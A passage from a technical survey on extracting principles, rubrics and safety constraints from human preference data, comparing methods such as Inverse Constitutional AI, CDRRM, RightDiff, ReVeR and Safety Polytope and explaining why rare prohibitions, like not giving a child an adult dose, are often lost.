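| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, ordinary standards | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100.0% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, standards reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% |

The synthetic figures come from the same pairs that produced the principles, so they may be too high. The last row is the best evidence for the method, because GPT-4o could only have reached 66.4 per cent on unseen pairs by following principles that went against its own judgement. Without the testing and filtering steps, it reached only 40.8 per cent.

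Agreement with preference labels is a weak measure of how well a constitution explains them. On the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o reproduced 72.6 per cent with no principles and slightly fewer, 68.5 per cent, with the constitution. A developer who saw only the second figure might conclude that the five principles explain two thirds of the labels, when GPT-4o's judgments already matched most of the annotators' preferences.

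The extracted rules also suggest a small mistake in the paper's description of its synthetic data. The paper says one of the arbitrary preferences is for green over blue, but the labels probably favoured blue. The best extracted constitution favours blue, and the best run reproduced 97 per cent of the labels. If the labels had favoured green, that constitution would probably have got all ten colour pairs wrong and could not have reproduced more than 67 per cent of the labels.

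### Why rare prohibitions drop out

The filtering step works better for broad preferences than for constraints. On 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, the rule "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 97.1 per cent of pairs and matched the annotators' choice in 57.1 per cent of those, a net score of about 140 per 1,000 pairs. A hypothetical rule, "Select the response that does not give a child an adult dose", might apply to 20 pairs in 1,000 and match the annotators' choice every time. Its net score would be only 20, even though annotators never chose a response that violated it. At 2 per cent of pairs, it would also fall below the 10 per cent threshold and be removed before the ranking. A developer can lower the threshold, but the rule about lengthy responses would still rank higher.

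The extracted principles do include prohibitions when the data contain enough violations. Findeis and colleagues ran the method on 100 pairs from the harmlessness half of the Helpful and Harmless data, where crowdworkers had deliberately provoked bad replies. Every constitution extracted from these pairs included a principle against promoting illegal actions, while those from the helpfulness half were often about tone and engagement. On AlpacaEval, half of the constitutions favoured verbose or redundant responses.

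Whether the method finds a prohibition therefore depends heavily on how many of the pairs test it. Findeis and colleagues warn that a dataset can contain a harmful bias that doesn't appear in the constitution. Constraints can be missing too, because annotators may firmly hold a rule but have had few occasions to apply it.

### Rules that nobody proposes

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, point out that the later steps only discard rules and never change them. If the proposal step misses a rule, no later step can recover it. In their trial runs, many proposals were too specific to be useful, such as "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq [a hot sauce]". The random choice in the third step can keep a rule like this and discard a better one from the same cluster.

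The simpler refinement asks the language model for more general rules and keeps the rule nearest the centre of each cluster. A more elaborate version represents each pair by the difference between the embeddings of its two responses, using separate embeddings for content, style and sentiment, and groups pairs with similar differences. The language model then proposes rules from three pairs from the same group at once. An accidental difference in one pair is less likely to occur in all three, although a common confound such as length still could.

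Henneking and Beger compared these versions with the original on unseen pairs. They also gave the judge a constitution of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, to see how many labels it would reproduce without useful guidance.

| Data | Irrelevant rules | Original method | Simpler refinement | Grouped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, five known principles | 62.50% | 92.00% | 94.00% | 93.00% |
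| UltraFeedback, clear differences only | 46.95% | 71.20% | 73.80% | 76.20% |
| Harmlessness data | 56.60% | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% |

Grouping helped on UltraFeedback, which had been filtered to pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Showing the ratings to the language model raised the simpler refinement's score from 73.8 to 76.8 per cent, which suggests that the strength of a judgement can help identify the reason for it.

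On the harmlessness data, where a developer would most expect to find prohibitions, the refinements made almost no difference. The extracted principles beat rules about cats and dogs by only four percentage points. This is consistent with the finding that constitutions from these data forbid illegal actions, because a principle can state a real prohibition and still predict few labels. In the audit described earlier, over two fifths of the preferred responses in this dataset were judged harmful, and a plain rule against harm often cannot predict which of two harmful responses was preferred.

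### Executors

A constitution also needs an executor, the procedure or model that applies the principles to judge a pair of responses. The choice of executor can matter a lot. When Findeis and colleagues tested principles that GPT-4o had written for the reversed AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o reproduced 66.4 per cent of the labels and GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced 39.5 per cent.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) studied this systematically in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They separated three jobs that the original method combines. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator model decides whether each principle applies and which response it favours, and an executor aggregates those decisions. They tested six language models on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, which includes many conversations about values and controversial subjects. Each of the 18 combinations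 of model and dataset produced a constitution of up to 30 principles.

The quality of a principle was measured by its coverage, which is the share of pairs to which it applies, and its accuracy, which is the share of those pairs on which it favours the response that people chose. ICAI+, a procedure meant to improve the principles, tests candidates on a small sample and discards the weak ones. If a principle does only moderately well, ICAI+ gives the discoverer some of the principle's successes and failures and prompts it for a better version, whereas the original method cannot revise a principle after proposing it.

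Averaged over the 18 combinations, coverage of the training pairs rose from about 14 to 51 per cent, but the share of unseen labels that a language model reproduced with the full list rose only from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent. Coverage and accuracy measure each principle separately, so ten versions of "give more detail" can all score well even though nine of them are redundant.

The next table shows how accurately five executors reproduced unseen labels. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The margins of error are about two or three percentage points.

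| Executor | How it decides | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | reads the list and both responses | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | counts the principles on each side | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Boosted trees | adds up many small decision trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | follows the most accurate principle that applies | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | follows one learned series of yes/no questions | 58.0% | 62.3% |

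With the same original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73.4 per cent of pairs. ICAI+ raised this to 78.4 per cent. When the two disagreed, one of them had to match the human label, and the accuracy figures imply that, with the original principles, the language model did so about 57 per cent of the time. Its extra judgement helped a little, but it isn't written in the constitution, so nobody can inspect or correct it there.

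A principle's meaning also varies between models. When two annotator models both judged an original principle applicable, they favoured the same response 72.2 per cent of the time, and 73.0 per cent with ICAI+. A single model agreed with itself on repeated runs 80.5 per cent of the time. Clifford and colleagues conclude that models interpret the text differently. That seems right, but for the original principles, repeated runs of the same model produce about 70 per cent as much disagreement as different models do. Much of the extra disagreement between models involves GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest model tested. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed with each other 79.9 per cent of the time, almost as often as a model agreed with itself.

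### Which principle comes first

For anyone looking for constraints, the most serious omission from these lists is an order of precedence. Take three principles for the painkiller question:

- Select the response that does not give the adult dose.
- Select the response that asks the child's weight.
- Select the response that uses bullet points.

One response asks for the patient's weight and uses bullet points but gives the adult dose. The other states the daily maximum in one plain sentence. A majority vote picks the response with the adult dose, by two principles to one. A priority vote picks the safe response if the dose principle ranks first, but not if the bullet-point principle does. A language model might pick either response. All of these executors follow the same constitution, which doesn't specify that one of its principles must never be outweighed.

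The wording "Select the response that" is also a problem because it only compares responses. If both responses give the adult dose, a constraint would reject both, but the principle favors neither, so the executor picks a winner on other grounds.

Some of the ICAI+ principles include exceptions that settle particular conflicts. One favours following quantitative constraints "unless it introduces factual inaccuracies or omits key elements", which puts accuracy and completeness above a numerical instruction. But 30 principles form 435 pairs that might conflict, and a few exceptions don't cover most of them.

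A developer could try to learn the order of the principles from the labels, as the priority vote does by ranking them by accuracy. A prohibition that annotators never broke would then go to the top, however rarely it applied, but so would many principles that matched the labels by chance. For one model on AlpacaEval, the median original principle was right every time it applied in training, but it applied to only 0.4 per cent of pairs, or about two out of 520, which is too few to distinguish an absolute rule from luck. On unseen pairs, the average accuracy of that model's principles was 59.4 per cent.

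An order of precedence is easy to write down. Clifford and colleagues show that a decision tree needs only 2d + 1 endpoints to represent a fixed order of d principles, or 61 for a list of 30. Representing a majority vote among an odd number of principles exactly takes at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. But the priority vote reproduced the labels slightly less well than the majority vote, perhaps because most choices between chat responses involve balancing several merits. A developer who picks the executor with the highest agreement with the labels may therefore choose one that allows every principle to be outvoted.

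### Different constitutions for the same labels

Clifford and colleagues describe two different constitutions that fit equally well. On PRISM, DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each extracted principles and then used them to judge 400 unseen pairs, reproducing 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of the labels respectively. DeepSeek's principles favoured responses that showed understanding of the user's concern, considered personal relationships or stayed in character. GPT-4o-mini's favoured responses that invited the user to elaborate, avoided repetition or gave practical advice about cash flow. The researchers chose these two runs because their scores matched, so the example shows that different constitutions can fit equally well but doesn't show how often this happens.

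It is also unclear how much either list contributed. Many of the principles are too narrow to apply often, and each model used its own list, so the similar scores may partly reflect preferences that the two models already shared. A judge with no constitution would be a useful comparison here, as it was on AlpacaEval.

Version spaces also contained competing rules, but each of those rules agreed with every example. Here, each constitution mispredicts about a third of the labels, so far more constitutions could fit the data equally well. Two judges with these scores could disagree on up to 68 per cent of the pairs if they never mislabelled the same pair.

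This matters most for rare prohibitions. Suppose two constitutions are identical except that one forbids giving a child the adult dose, and this prohibition is relevant to 2 per cent of pairs. Even if the constitution with the prohibition got all those pairs right and the other got them all wrong, their scores would differ by only two percentage points, which is within the usual margin of error. Agreement with the labels may therefore not show whether the prohibition belongs in the list, even though omitting it could be dangerous for a child.

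Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a well-fitting constitution is rarely unique and does not show what the annotators were thinking. They argue that such a constitution can still serve as a warning. If a harmful principle reproduces the labels, a reward model trained on the same data might learn it, even if no annotator intended it.

### Adding reasons and stated values

Annotators' own explanations can rule out some of the competing principles that fit a preference pair. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a public dataset that includes written reasons. A user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both responses politely ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer one, which names the two unfamiliar words. From the pair alone, a language model might infer a preference for detail, but the annotator explained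 that the shorter response seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English".

The Grounded Constitutional AI method draws on two sources. A language model rewrites the HelpSteer2 reasons as general principles, much as the learners described earlier relied on a teacher to name the deciding feature. It also extracts principles from a PRISM survey in which people described how AI should behave before talking to any of the models. The method clusters each source's principles separately and summarises those nearest the centre of each cluster. The final constitution takes five principles from each source.

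The method scores principles from the written reasons by how well they predict preferences, using the formula

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{relevant pairs} + 9}$$

A principle that is right on 180 of 300 relevant pairs scores 0.58, while one that is right on all three of its relevant pairs scores 0.25. Adding 9 to the denominator makes it harder for a principle to rank highly by being right on a few pairs by chance, but it also lowers the rank of prohibitions that apply to few pairs. This doesn't affect the survey principles, which the method ranks by how closely the statements in each cluster agree.

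The two constitutions differ much as the scoring suggests. The original algorithm, run on HelpSteer2, produced ten principles about structure, detail, politeness and helpfulness, but none prohibiting harm. The grounded constitution requires the AI to avoid giving false or harmful information and to act without bias, and also includes principles about friendliness and clear instructions. The prohibition probably came from the survey, where 10.7 per cent of the records contained words related to safety, compared with 2.5 per cent of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Bell and colleagues explain that models have already learned to avoid the worst behaviour, so annotators seldom see it and have little reason to mention it.

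This is a sensible way to add a prohibition to a constitution, but it does not extract the prohibition from preference pairs. The survey respondents were not the HelpSteer2 annotators, and nobody had them compare responses to test whether they would apply their stated values consistently.

The evaluation mostly measured which constitution people liked. Of 51 participants who saw both, 40 preferred the grounded constitution for governing AI in the United States and 10 preferred the original. Forty-three rated the grounded one higher for moral grounding, and two rated it lower. But when 50 other people judged the principles individually, they agreed with both sets about equally and rated the original principles slightly higher for fairness. The first group seems to have responded to what the whole list covered, especially safety and ethics. Because the survey compared complete constitutions,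 it cannot show how much the written reasons contributed. Approval of a constitution also doesn't show that it describes how anyone labelled the pairs.

Bell and colleagues also trained two copies of the language model Mistral-7B, one on each constitution, and read their responses to 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11 per cent of responses from the grounded model and 37 per cent from the other. Even 11 per cent is a lot for a model whose constitution forbids harmful information. One possible reason is that each pair of responses was compared on a single principle picked at random during training. With ten principles, the prohibition on harmful information was applied in only about a tenth of the comparisons, so it had no more weight than the principle on giving clear, step-by-step instructions.

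## Deriving must and must-not rules from each pair

A language model can write a separate list of principles for each pair instead of one list for the whole dataset. It compares the two responses and turns their differences into a rubric, a set of criteria for judging responses to that prompt. Some criteria are hard rules, which a response either passes or fails, and its other merits should not outweigh a failure. Writing a rubric for each pair leaves room for rare prohibitions that broad preferences might crowd out of a five-principle constitution. But several differences may still explain a single pair's label equally well.

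### Hard rules from the request

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, take hard rules from the request and softer criteria, called principles, from the comparison. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A language model turns each explicit demand in the request, such as a length limit, into a hard rule.
2. It reads the chosen and rejected responses and lists specific reasons why the chosen one is better.
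3. It rewrites each reason as a general principle that mentions no names, facts or topics from the pair.
4. A language model judges the pair by the finished rubric. If it picks the rejected response, the researchers discard the rubric.

They then train one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge pairs by them. In one example, a user asks for a description of a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges prefer the longer response for its detail, but the new judge rejects it for breaking the paragraph limit.

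The procedure suits constraints that users state, but many safety constraints are unstated. A parent who asks how much painkiller a child may take doesn't add "and leave out the adult dose". If the rejected response gives that dose, the model can detect this in the second step, but the third step requires it to remove the topic. The specific prohibition might then become a vague description of a good response, labelled as a principle, such as "The response avoids information that does not apply to the person concerned".

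Across ten sets of test pairs, the version with 8 billion parameters picked the preferred response 70.1 per cent of the time on average. The best rival of similar size scored 61.7 per cent, and the same base model, prompted to write rubrics and judge without extra training, scored 57.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues credit the gain over the base model to contrastive rubrics and the filter in the fourth step. However, training on rubrics that a stronger model had written without comparing responses might also have raised the base model's score.

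### The fewest rules that separate a pair

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do test the comparison separately, and they derive their hard rules from both the responses and the request. A large language model first examines each response under headings such as factual accuracy, completeness and safety. For every finding, it must quote the relevant passage of the response and the part of the request it relates to, and rate any failure from 0 (mild) to 3 (severe).

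The model then turns the two sets of findings into "must" or "forbid" rules. Each rule has to be one that a single response can pass or fail, and it has to distinguish the two responses. The model is told to use as few rules as possible and to add principles only if the rules don't determine which response is better. As in OpenRubrics, the researchers discard any rubric that leads a judge to choose the wrong response.

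These types correspond closely to Winston's updates, with "must" rules matching his enforcement pointers and "forbid" rules matching his rejection pointers. But Winston's program kept revising one description with each new scene, whereas CDRRM starts afresh with each pair, so no later example can correct a bad rule. Winston's program, as MIT now teaches it, also ignored a negative example that differed from the description in two ways, while CDRRM has to choose among the differences in a pair.

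The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 3,000 of these rubrics and gave its output to an untrained copy of the same model, which acted as judge. The table shows how often the judge picked the preferred response.

| Rubric given to the judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 76.4% |
| Written in one step, without the separate findings | 86.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
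| CDRRM | 90.4% | 86.1% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges choose correct content over attractive style, the one-step rubrics hardly helped. In one example, the question was whether JavaScript runs in the browser or on the server. Both answers passed all three of the one-step rubric's factual rules, so the judge defaulted to its own preference and chose the longer answer, which stopped mid-sentence. CDRRM's rubric required a complete answer, and with it the judge chose correctly.

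A rule can produce the right verdict for the wrong reason. For the long, bulleted, apologetic reply about painkillers, a rubric that forbids answers over 100 words and one that requires stating the maximum daily dose would both pass the filter. Asking for the fewest rules doesn't help to choose between them, since each rubric has only one rule. The choice therefore depends on the model's judgement about which failure is serious and which the request supports.

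The published examples show this judgement going wrong. For a request that says only "give me an executive summary" of a company's website, CDRRM forbids headers and bullet points that the user didn't ask for. The rejected summary was also cut off, a much better reason to reject it. In the JavaScript example, a second rule requires a clear conclusion, and the judge found one only in the chosen answer. But the rejected answer closes with a sentence that begins "In summary", and the chosen answer has no separate conclusion. In a geometry problem, one rule states the correct answer. This makes judging easy, but if the model had worked out the wrong answer, the rule would have forbidden the right one.

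### Sorting the differences first

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, try to remove such rules by sorting the differences before writing any criteria. Their judge, also called RightDiff, works in four stages:

1. **Differences.** The model lists up to six differences, with a short quotation from each response, and marks each one material or immaterial. A material difference changes a conclusion, affects required content, breaks a requirement or creates a safety problem. Length, wording and decoration are immaterial unless the user asked for them or the content is otherwise identical.
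2. **Rubric.** It turns the material differences into two to five hard rules, each with a test and a quotation from the request that supports it. A rule may not name the correct answer or mention either response. The model may add up to two principles.
3. **Evaluation.** It compares the responses on one criterion at a time and records a winner or a tie.
4. **Judgment.** It weighs these results and picks a response.

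For the long painkiller reply, the missing maximum daily dose should be material, but the length, bullets and apology should not. The only hard rule left would be "The response states the maximum for 24 hours".

To make training examples, a much larger model carried out the four stages in separate steps. In the second step it saw only the request and the list of differences, which included quotations from both responses, so that it could not search the full responses for convenient reasons to prefer one. The model never saw the human label. The researchers later discarded examples whose winner did not match the label or whose quotations did not appear word for word in the responses. The trained judge instead writes all four stages in one pass, with both responses in view.

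This procedure assumes in advance which differences matter. If annotators rating answers for a telephone service rejected anything over 100 words, but the prompts didn't mention the limit, RightDiff would mark length as immaterial and could not learn the rule. The instructions also work poorly for near misses. They require points in favour of each response and treat a one-sided list as invalid, but a rejected response that differs only by adding the adult dose may have nothing in its favour.

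RightDiff's hard rules aren't quite hard in this report's sense either, because the model weighs them in the last stage, and a response can break one and still win. Each rule also has a priority from 1 to 6, and safety comes fifth, below clarity and concision. A separate instruction tells the model to prefer a safe refusal to unsafe compliance, but in the painkiller example, the alternative to the response with the adult dose isn't a refusal.

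### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Chen and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 of the examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 further pairs that it judged inconsistently. For each pair, the model writes eight judgments, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a correct judgment based on length gets the same reward as one based on a factual error, and the model learns nothing from a pair when all eight verdicts are correct, because the rewards are equal.

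The researchers therefore compare the model's differences and rules with a list of K reference reasons, taken from the larger model's work on the same pair. The reward is

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct verdict}] \times \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

where s_ij, from 0 to 1, is another language model's rating of how fully the judge's claim i expresses reference reason j. Suppose there are four reference reasons and the best matches score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. A correct verdict then earns 2.25/4, or about 0.56. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons.

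Two restrictions make the score harder to inflate. Each claim can match only one reference reason, so a vague remark can't count several times. If there are n reference reasons, only the judge's first n claims count, so a long list of guesses doesn't raise the score. When the researchers removed this limit, the average number of differences per pair rose from 3.3 to 8.1.

They tested the effect on pairs whose annotators agreed, taken from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset that includes annotators' written explanations. In the table, "reasons recovered" is the share of reference reasons that the judge found, and the last column shows correct verdicts without matching reasons.

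| Version | Correct verdicts | Reasons recovered | Correct without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| Trained on examples | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts alone | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then rewarded for verdicts plus reasons, added together | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Then rewarded by the formula above | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

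The third row is the most important for learning constraints. Rewarding verdicts alone slightly improved accuracy, but the stated reasons got much worse. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed that the judge's rules had become a poorer guide to why one response was better. Adding the two rewards worked less well than multiplying them because a judgment with plausible reasons and the wrong winner still earned some reward.

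However, a language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference reasons for this test, although the paper describes them as human consensus. Another Qwen model wrote the training reasons, and RightDiff is built on Qwen. Some of the rise to 79.6 per cent may therefore come from learning how Qwen models describe differences. That objection applies less to the gain in accuracy, which is measured against human labels. Results on RM-Bench, which don't rely on written reasons, also support the main finding. Rewarding verdicts alone lowered accuracy there from 73.5 to 71.8 per cent, while the full method raised it to 76.1.

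RightDiff is not clearly the best judge of safety. It scored 86.0 per cent on the safety part of RewardBench, below the scalar reward models SteerLM-RM-70B (92.8), ArmoRM (90.5) and InternLM2-7B-Reward (87.2), which give each response a single number. SteerLM-RM-70B scored only 51.2 per cent on RM-Bench's safety questions, so its lead on RewardBench may be partly due to style. But ArmoRM scored 92.4 on the RM-Bench questions, the same as RightDiff. The paper's claim that RightDiff surpasses all open-source reward models holds only for the average scores of the models it compared. With a base model of the same size, CDRRM has higher published scores, at 90.4 per cent on RewardBench and 86.1 on RM-Bench, against RightDiff's 86.1 and 76.1.

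### Requirements that both responses meet

Two of the OpenRubrics researchers, Liu and Wang (2026), have since raised a more basic objection to taking criteria from responses. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, they point out that such criteria can miss any requirement that all the observed responses satisfy, or that all of them violate, because comparing responses reveals only their differences.

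The painkiller rule, "daily maximum (M) required, adult dose (D) forbidden", shows what goes wrong even with perfect labels and clean pairs:

| Chosen | Rejected | Rule from the difference | A bad response that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| has M, no D | has M and D | forbid D | one with neither M nor D |
| has M, no D | has neither | must state M | one with both M and D |
| has neither | has D, no M | forbid D | the chosen response itself |

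In the first row, both responses state the daily maximum, so comparing them doesn't show whether stating it is required. The version space described earlier correctly leaves this open. After the acceptable response and this near miss, 32 rules remain, of which 16 require M and 16 do not. A model told to write the fewest rules that separate the pair will write only "forbid D", the most general of the 32, which treats M as unnecessary even though the examples haven't settled whether it is.

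This does no harm if the rubric is used only on the pair it came from, because a requirement that both responses meet doesn't help to choose between them. But if a developer applies the rubric to new responses, for instance to train an assistant, the assistant could leave out the daily maximum without losing any reward.

It also weakens one of the arguments for short rubrics. In *CDRRM*, Liu and colleagues randomly deleted criteria from an existing rubric dataset and retrained a judge. Accuracy fell by at most 0.42 percentage points, and they concluded that many criteria were redundant. But that accuracy measures only whether the judge picks the right response from a pair, so deleting a requirement that both responses meet would not lower it.

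The objection does not apply equally to the methods. OpenRubrics takes its hard rules from the request, so it can include an explicit requirement that both responses meet. RightDiff allows a hard rule only if it comes from a material difference between the responses.

### Rules from the task alone

Liu and Wang's alternative, ReVeR, writes the rubric without any responses. A model reasons about what the user wants, which requirements are binding, what a competent reader would expect, and how a response could fail while looking relevant. A judge then scores each response separately, giving 0 or 1 for each hard rule and 0 to 100 for each principle. With H hard rules and P principles, the total is

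$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{H} s_i + \frac{1}{101\,P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} s_j$$

The second term is always less than 1, so a high score on the principles can't make up for a broken hard rule. Suppose that a rubric contains both painkiller rules and one principle about clarity. A response that gives the adult dose but gets 100 for clarity scores 1 + 100/101, or 1.99. A response that obeys both rules but gets only 20 for clarity scores 2 + 20/101, or 2.20. A response passes every hard rule exactly when its total is at least H, and preference scores have no such threshold. The total weights all hard rules equally, so a response loses one point for breaking the rule about the adult dose, the same as for breaking a rule about format.

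The judge can run short programs to check rules that involve counting. In one case, a user wanted the letter p to appear at least 15 times. ReVeR and an earlier system both wrote that rule correctly. ReVeR's program counted 16 in one response and 13 in the other. The earlier system's judge didn't count the letters and chose the response with 13.

Liu and Wang tested the rubrics themselves by comparing them with rubrics that experts had written from the instructions alone. "Found" is the share of the experts' criteria that a model's rubric included, and "matched" is the share of the model's criteria that the experts had also listed.

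| Rubric writer | Chat: found | Chat: matched | Instructions: found | Instructions: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics model | 28.9% | 20.3% | 43.8% | 26.4% |
| ReVeR | 31.1% | 37.5% | 47.2% | 48.3% |
| ReVeR, further trained to separate pairs | 27.4% | 29.3% | 39.2% | 39.0% |

If comparison causes models to overlook requirements, ReVeR should find more of the experts' criteria. It finds only 2.2 and 3.4 percentage points more, and still misses over half of them. Its main advantage is that it writes fewer criteria that the experts didn't list. The two systems also learned from different teacher models, so the difference in method may not explain all of ReVeR's advantage.

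The last row, which is stronger evidence, shows the same ReVeR model after further training that rewarded it only when its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher. Its average accuracy on preference pairs rose from 68.1 to 69.1 per cent, but it found fewer of the experts' criteria. For instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules in its rubrics fell from 66.1 to 52.5 per cent, and many of the lost criteria were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. If both responses are in Spanish, that rule scores them equally and earns no reward, whereas a graded principle about accuracy can nearly always separate them.

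Rules written from the task alone can miss what annotators required. In ReVeR's main training, the preference labels only filter the examples, and the criteria reflect a language model's existing assumptions about the task. If annotators consistently rejected painkiller advice that didn't mention a pharmacist, and the model wouldn't produce that rule from the task alone, only a comparison of responses could reveal it.

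### Choosing pairs that expose missing rules

A comparison can also reveal a requirement that both responses meet if someone adds a response that doesn't meet it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this as part of a method for building one bank of rules from many pairs. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples nearest to it.

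A language model first writes rules that distinguish the responses in each pair, and the researchers merge duplicates. For a new prompt, a small network selects the relevant rules. The chosen response's lead over the rejected one is

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, w_i\, z_i$$

where α_i is the relevance of rule i to the prompt, w_i is its general importance, and z_i, between −1.25 and 1.25, records which response does better on it. Suppose the bank has two relevant rules, each with α = 0.5. The chosen response wins clearly on "leaves out the adult dose", which has a weight of 2, and loses clearly on "sets out the steps as a list", which has a weight of 1. Then F = 1.25 − 0.625 = 0.625. The ranking is correct, but a weight of 3 for lists would reverse it, so this method also allows a prohibition to be outvoted.

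Pairs whose lead is negative or below a set threshold are called support pairs, and these guide the next round:

1. For each support pair, a language model writes a probe, which is a plausible response that is worse than the chosen one in at least one substantive way.
2. From the probe, the original rejected response and any other available responses, the program picks the one that the current rules separate least well from the chosen response.
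3. The language model writes new rules from the support pairs and these harder comparisons.
4. The program refits the weights and removes rules that are redundant or that rarely matter.

If both original painkiller responses state the daily maximum, a probe that omits it would make the requirement appear as a difference, but only if the language model generates such a probe. The method also assumes that the probe is worse without having a person check, so the new rule may reflect the model's judgment rather than the annotators'. A support pair can also have a negative lead because an annotator mislabelled it, and the method would then look for a rule to explain the mistake.

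Sun and colleagues built their bank from 36,591 HelpSteer3 pairs and tested it on RubricBench, the source of the experts' rubrics in Liu and Wang's comparison. With the same judge throughout, overall accuracy was 59.0 per cent using rubrics the judge wrote itself, 82.8 using the bank and 83.1 using the experts' rubrics.

It did less well on safety, where the three figures were 48.8, 83.8 and 92.5 per cent. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to rare, high-stakes distinctions such as when to refuse and which warnings to include. The training pairs may also be partly responsible, because they covered general questions, code, several languages and science but had no separate safety category. The bank may therefore have had few pairs in which the label depended on a safety rule.

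## Learning constraints as costs and boundaries

The hard rules in the last section are readable, but several of the judges that apply them can still let other merits outweigh a violation. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually learn a cost function separate from the reward, or a boundary around safe behaviour, and require the system to stay within a limit. This makes a prohibition easier to enforce, but the learned cost or boundary is usually a set of numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

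### A limit instead of a penalty

The constrained Markov decision process from the first section describes a system that acts in steps. At step t it is in state s_t and takes action a_t. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The system's way of choosing actions is its policy, π, and the best policy solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

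Here r is the reward, c_j is the cost for the j-th constraint and d_j is its limit. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps a little less weight.

An earlier example shows how a limit differs from a penalty. Giving the adult dose lowered a response's score by 3 points, and adding an explanation raised it by 4. Suppose an assistant includes both the explanation and the adult dose with probability p, and otherwise writes a plain response. Its expected score is 4p − 3p = p, which is highest at p = 1, so it always gives the dose. A limit instead replaces the penalty with a cost of 1 for each response that gives the dose, and requires the expected cost to be at most 0.01. The expected reward is then 4p and the expected cost is p, so the best permitted choice is p = 0.01, even if the explanation were worth 400 points.

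Developers often enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and raises λ whenever the average cost is over the limit. So λ still sets a rate for trading reward against cost, but that rate isn't fixed in advance. In the example, λ would have to rise to about 4, or to about 400 if the explanation were worth that much. The finite penalties that a reward model learns from preferences don't adjust like this. The method works only if the cost function measures the right thing, though, and somebody has to write that function or learn it from data.

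### Inferring limits from safe behaviour

Inverse constraint learning tries to recover the constraint from demonstrations. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's goal from the expert's actions. If a courier who is clearly in a hurry walks around a lawn, a ban on crossing it would explain the detour. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trace this approach to Scobee and Sastry's work in 2020. They object that it needs detailed expert demonstrations, which can be expensive or impossible to collect.

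We can infer a constraint from a courier's detour only if we know that the courier is in a hurry. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) summarises a method by Lindner and colleagues that bounds safe behaviour without knowing the rewards. The method represents each policy by its average total for each of several features, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of those totals. If several policies are safe, any weighted average of them is also safe, because each of its costs is the same weighted average of their costs, which are all within the limit. This argument doesn't depend on the rewards, so the demonstrators may all have had different goals.

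Suppose three safe drivers have these totals for speeding and for driving close to other cars: (0.2, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2). A driver at (0.4, 0.4) is halfway between the second and third, so must be safe. A driver at (0.5, 0.5) is outside the triangle formed by the three points, so may be safe, but the demonstrations don't prove it. The triangle is similar to the most specific rule in a version space because it is based only on acceptable examples and is as strict as they allow.

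### A boundary inside a language model

Chen and colleagues apply this geometry to the activations of a language model. They could not compute the exact region, because the time needed by the usual algorithm grows roughly as the number of examples raised to half the number of dimensions, and two of their three models represent each token with 4,096 numbers. Their method, Safety Polytope (SaP), trains a classifier instead:

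1. A language model reads texts labelled safe or unsafe, and the program records its activations at one layer.
2. A small network called the concept encoder turns these activations into 16,384 features. As in a sparse autoencoder, a penalty keeps most of the features inactive.
3. Training fits K limits on the features f, each of the form φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k.

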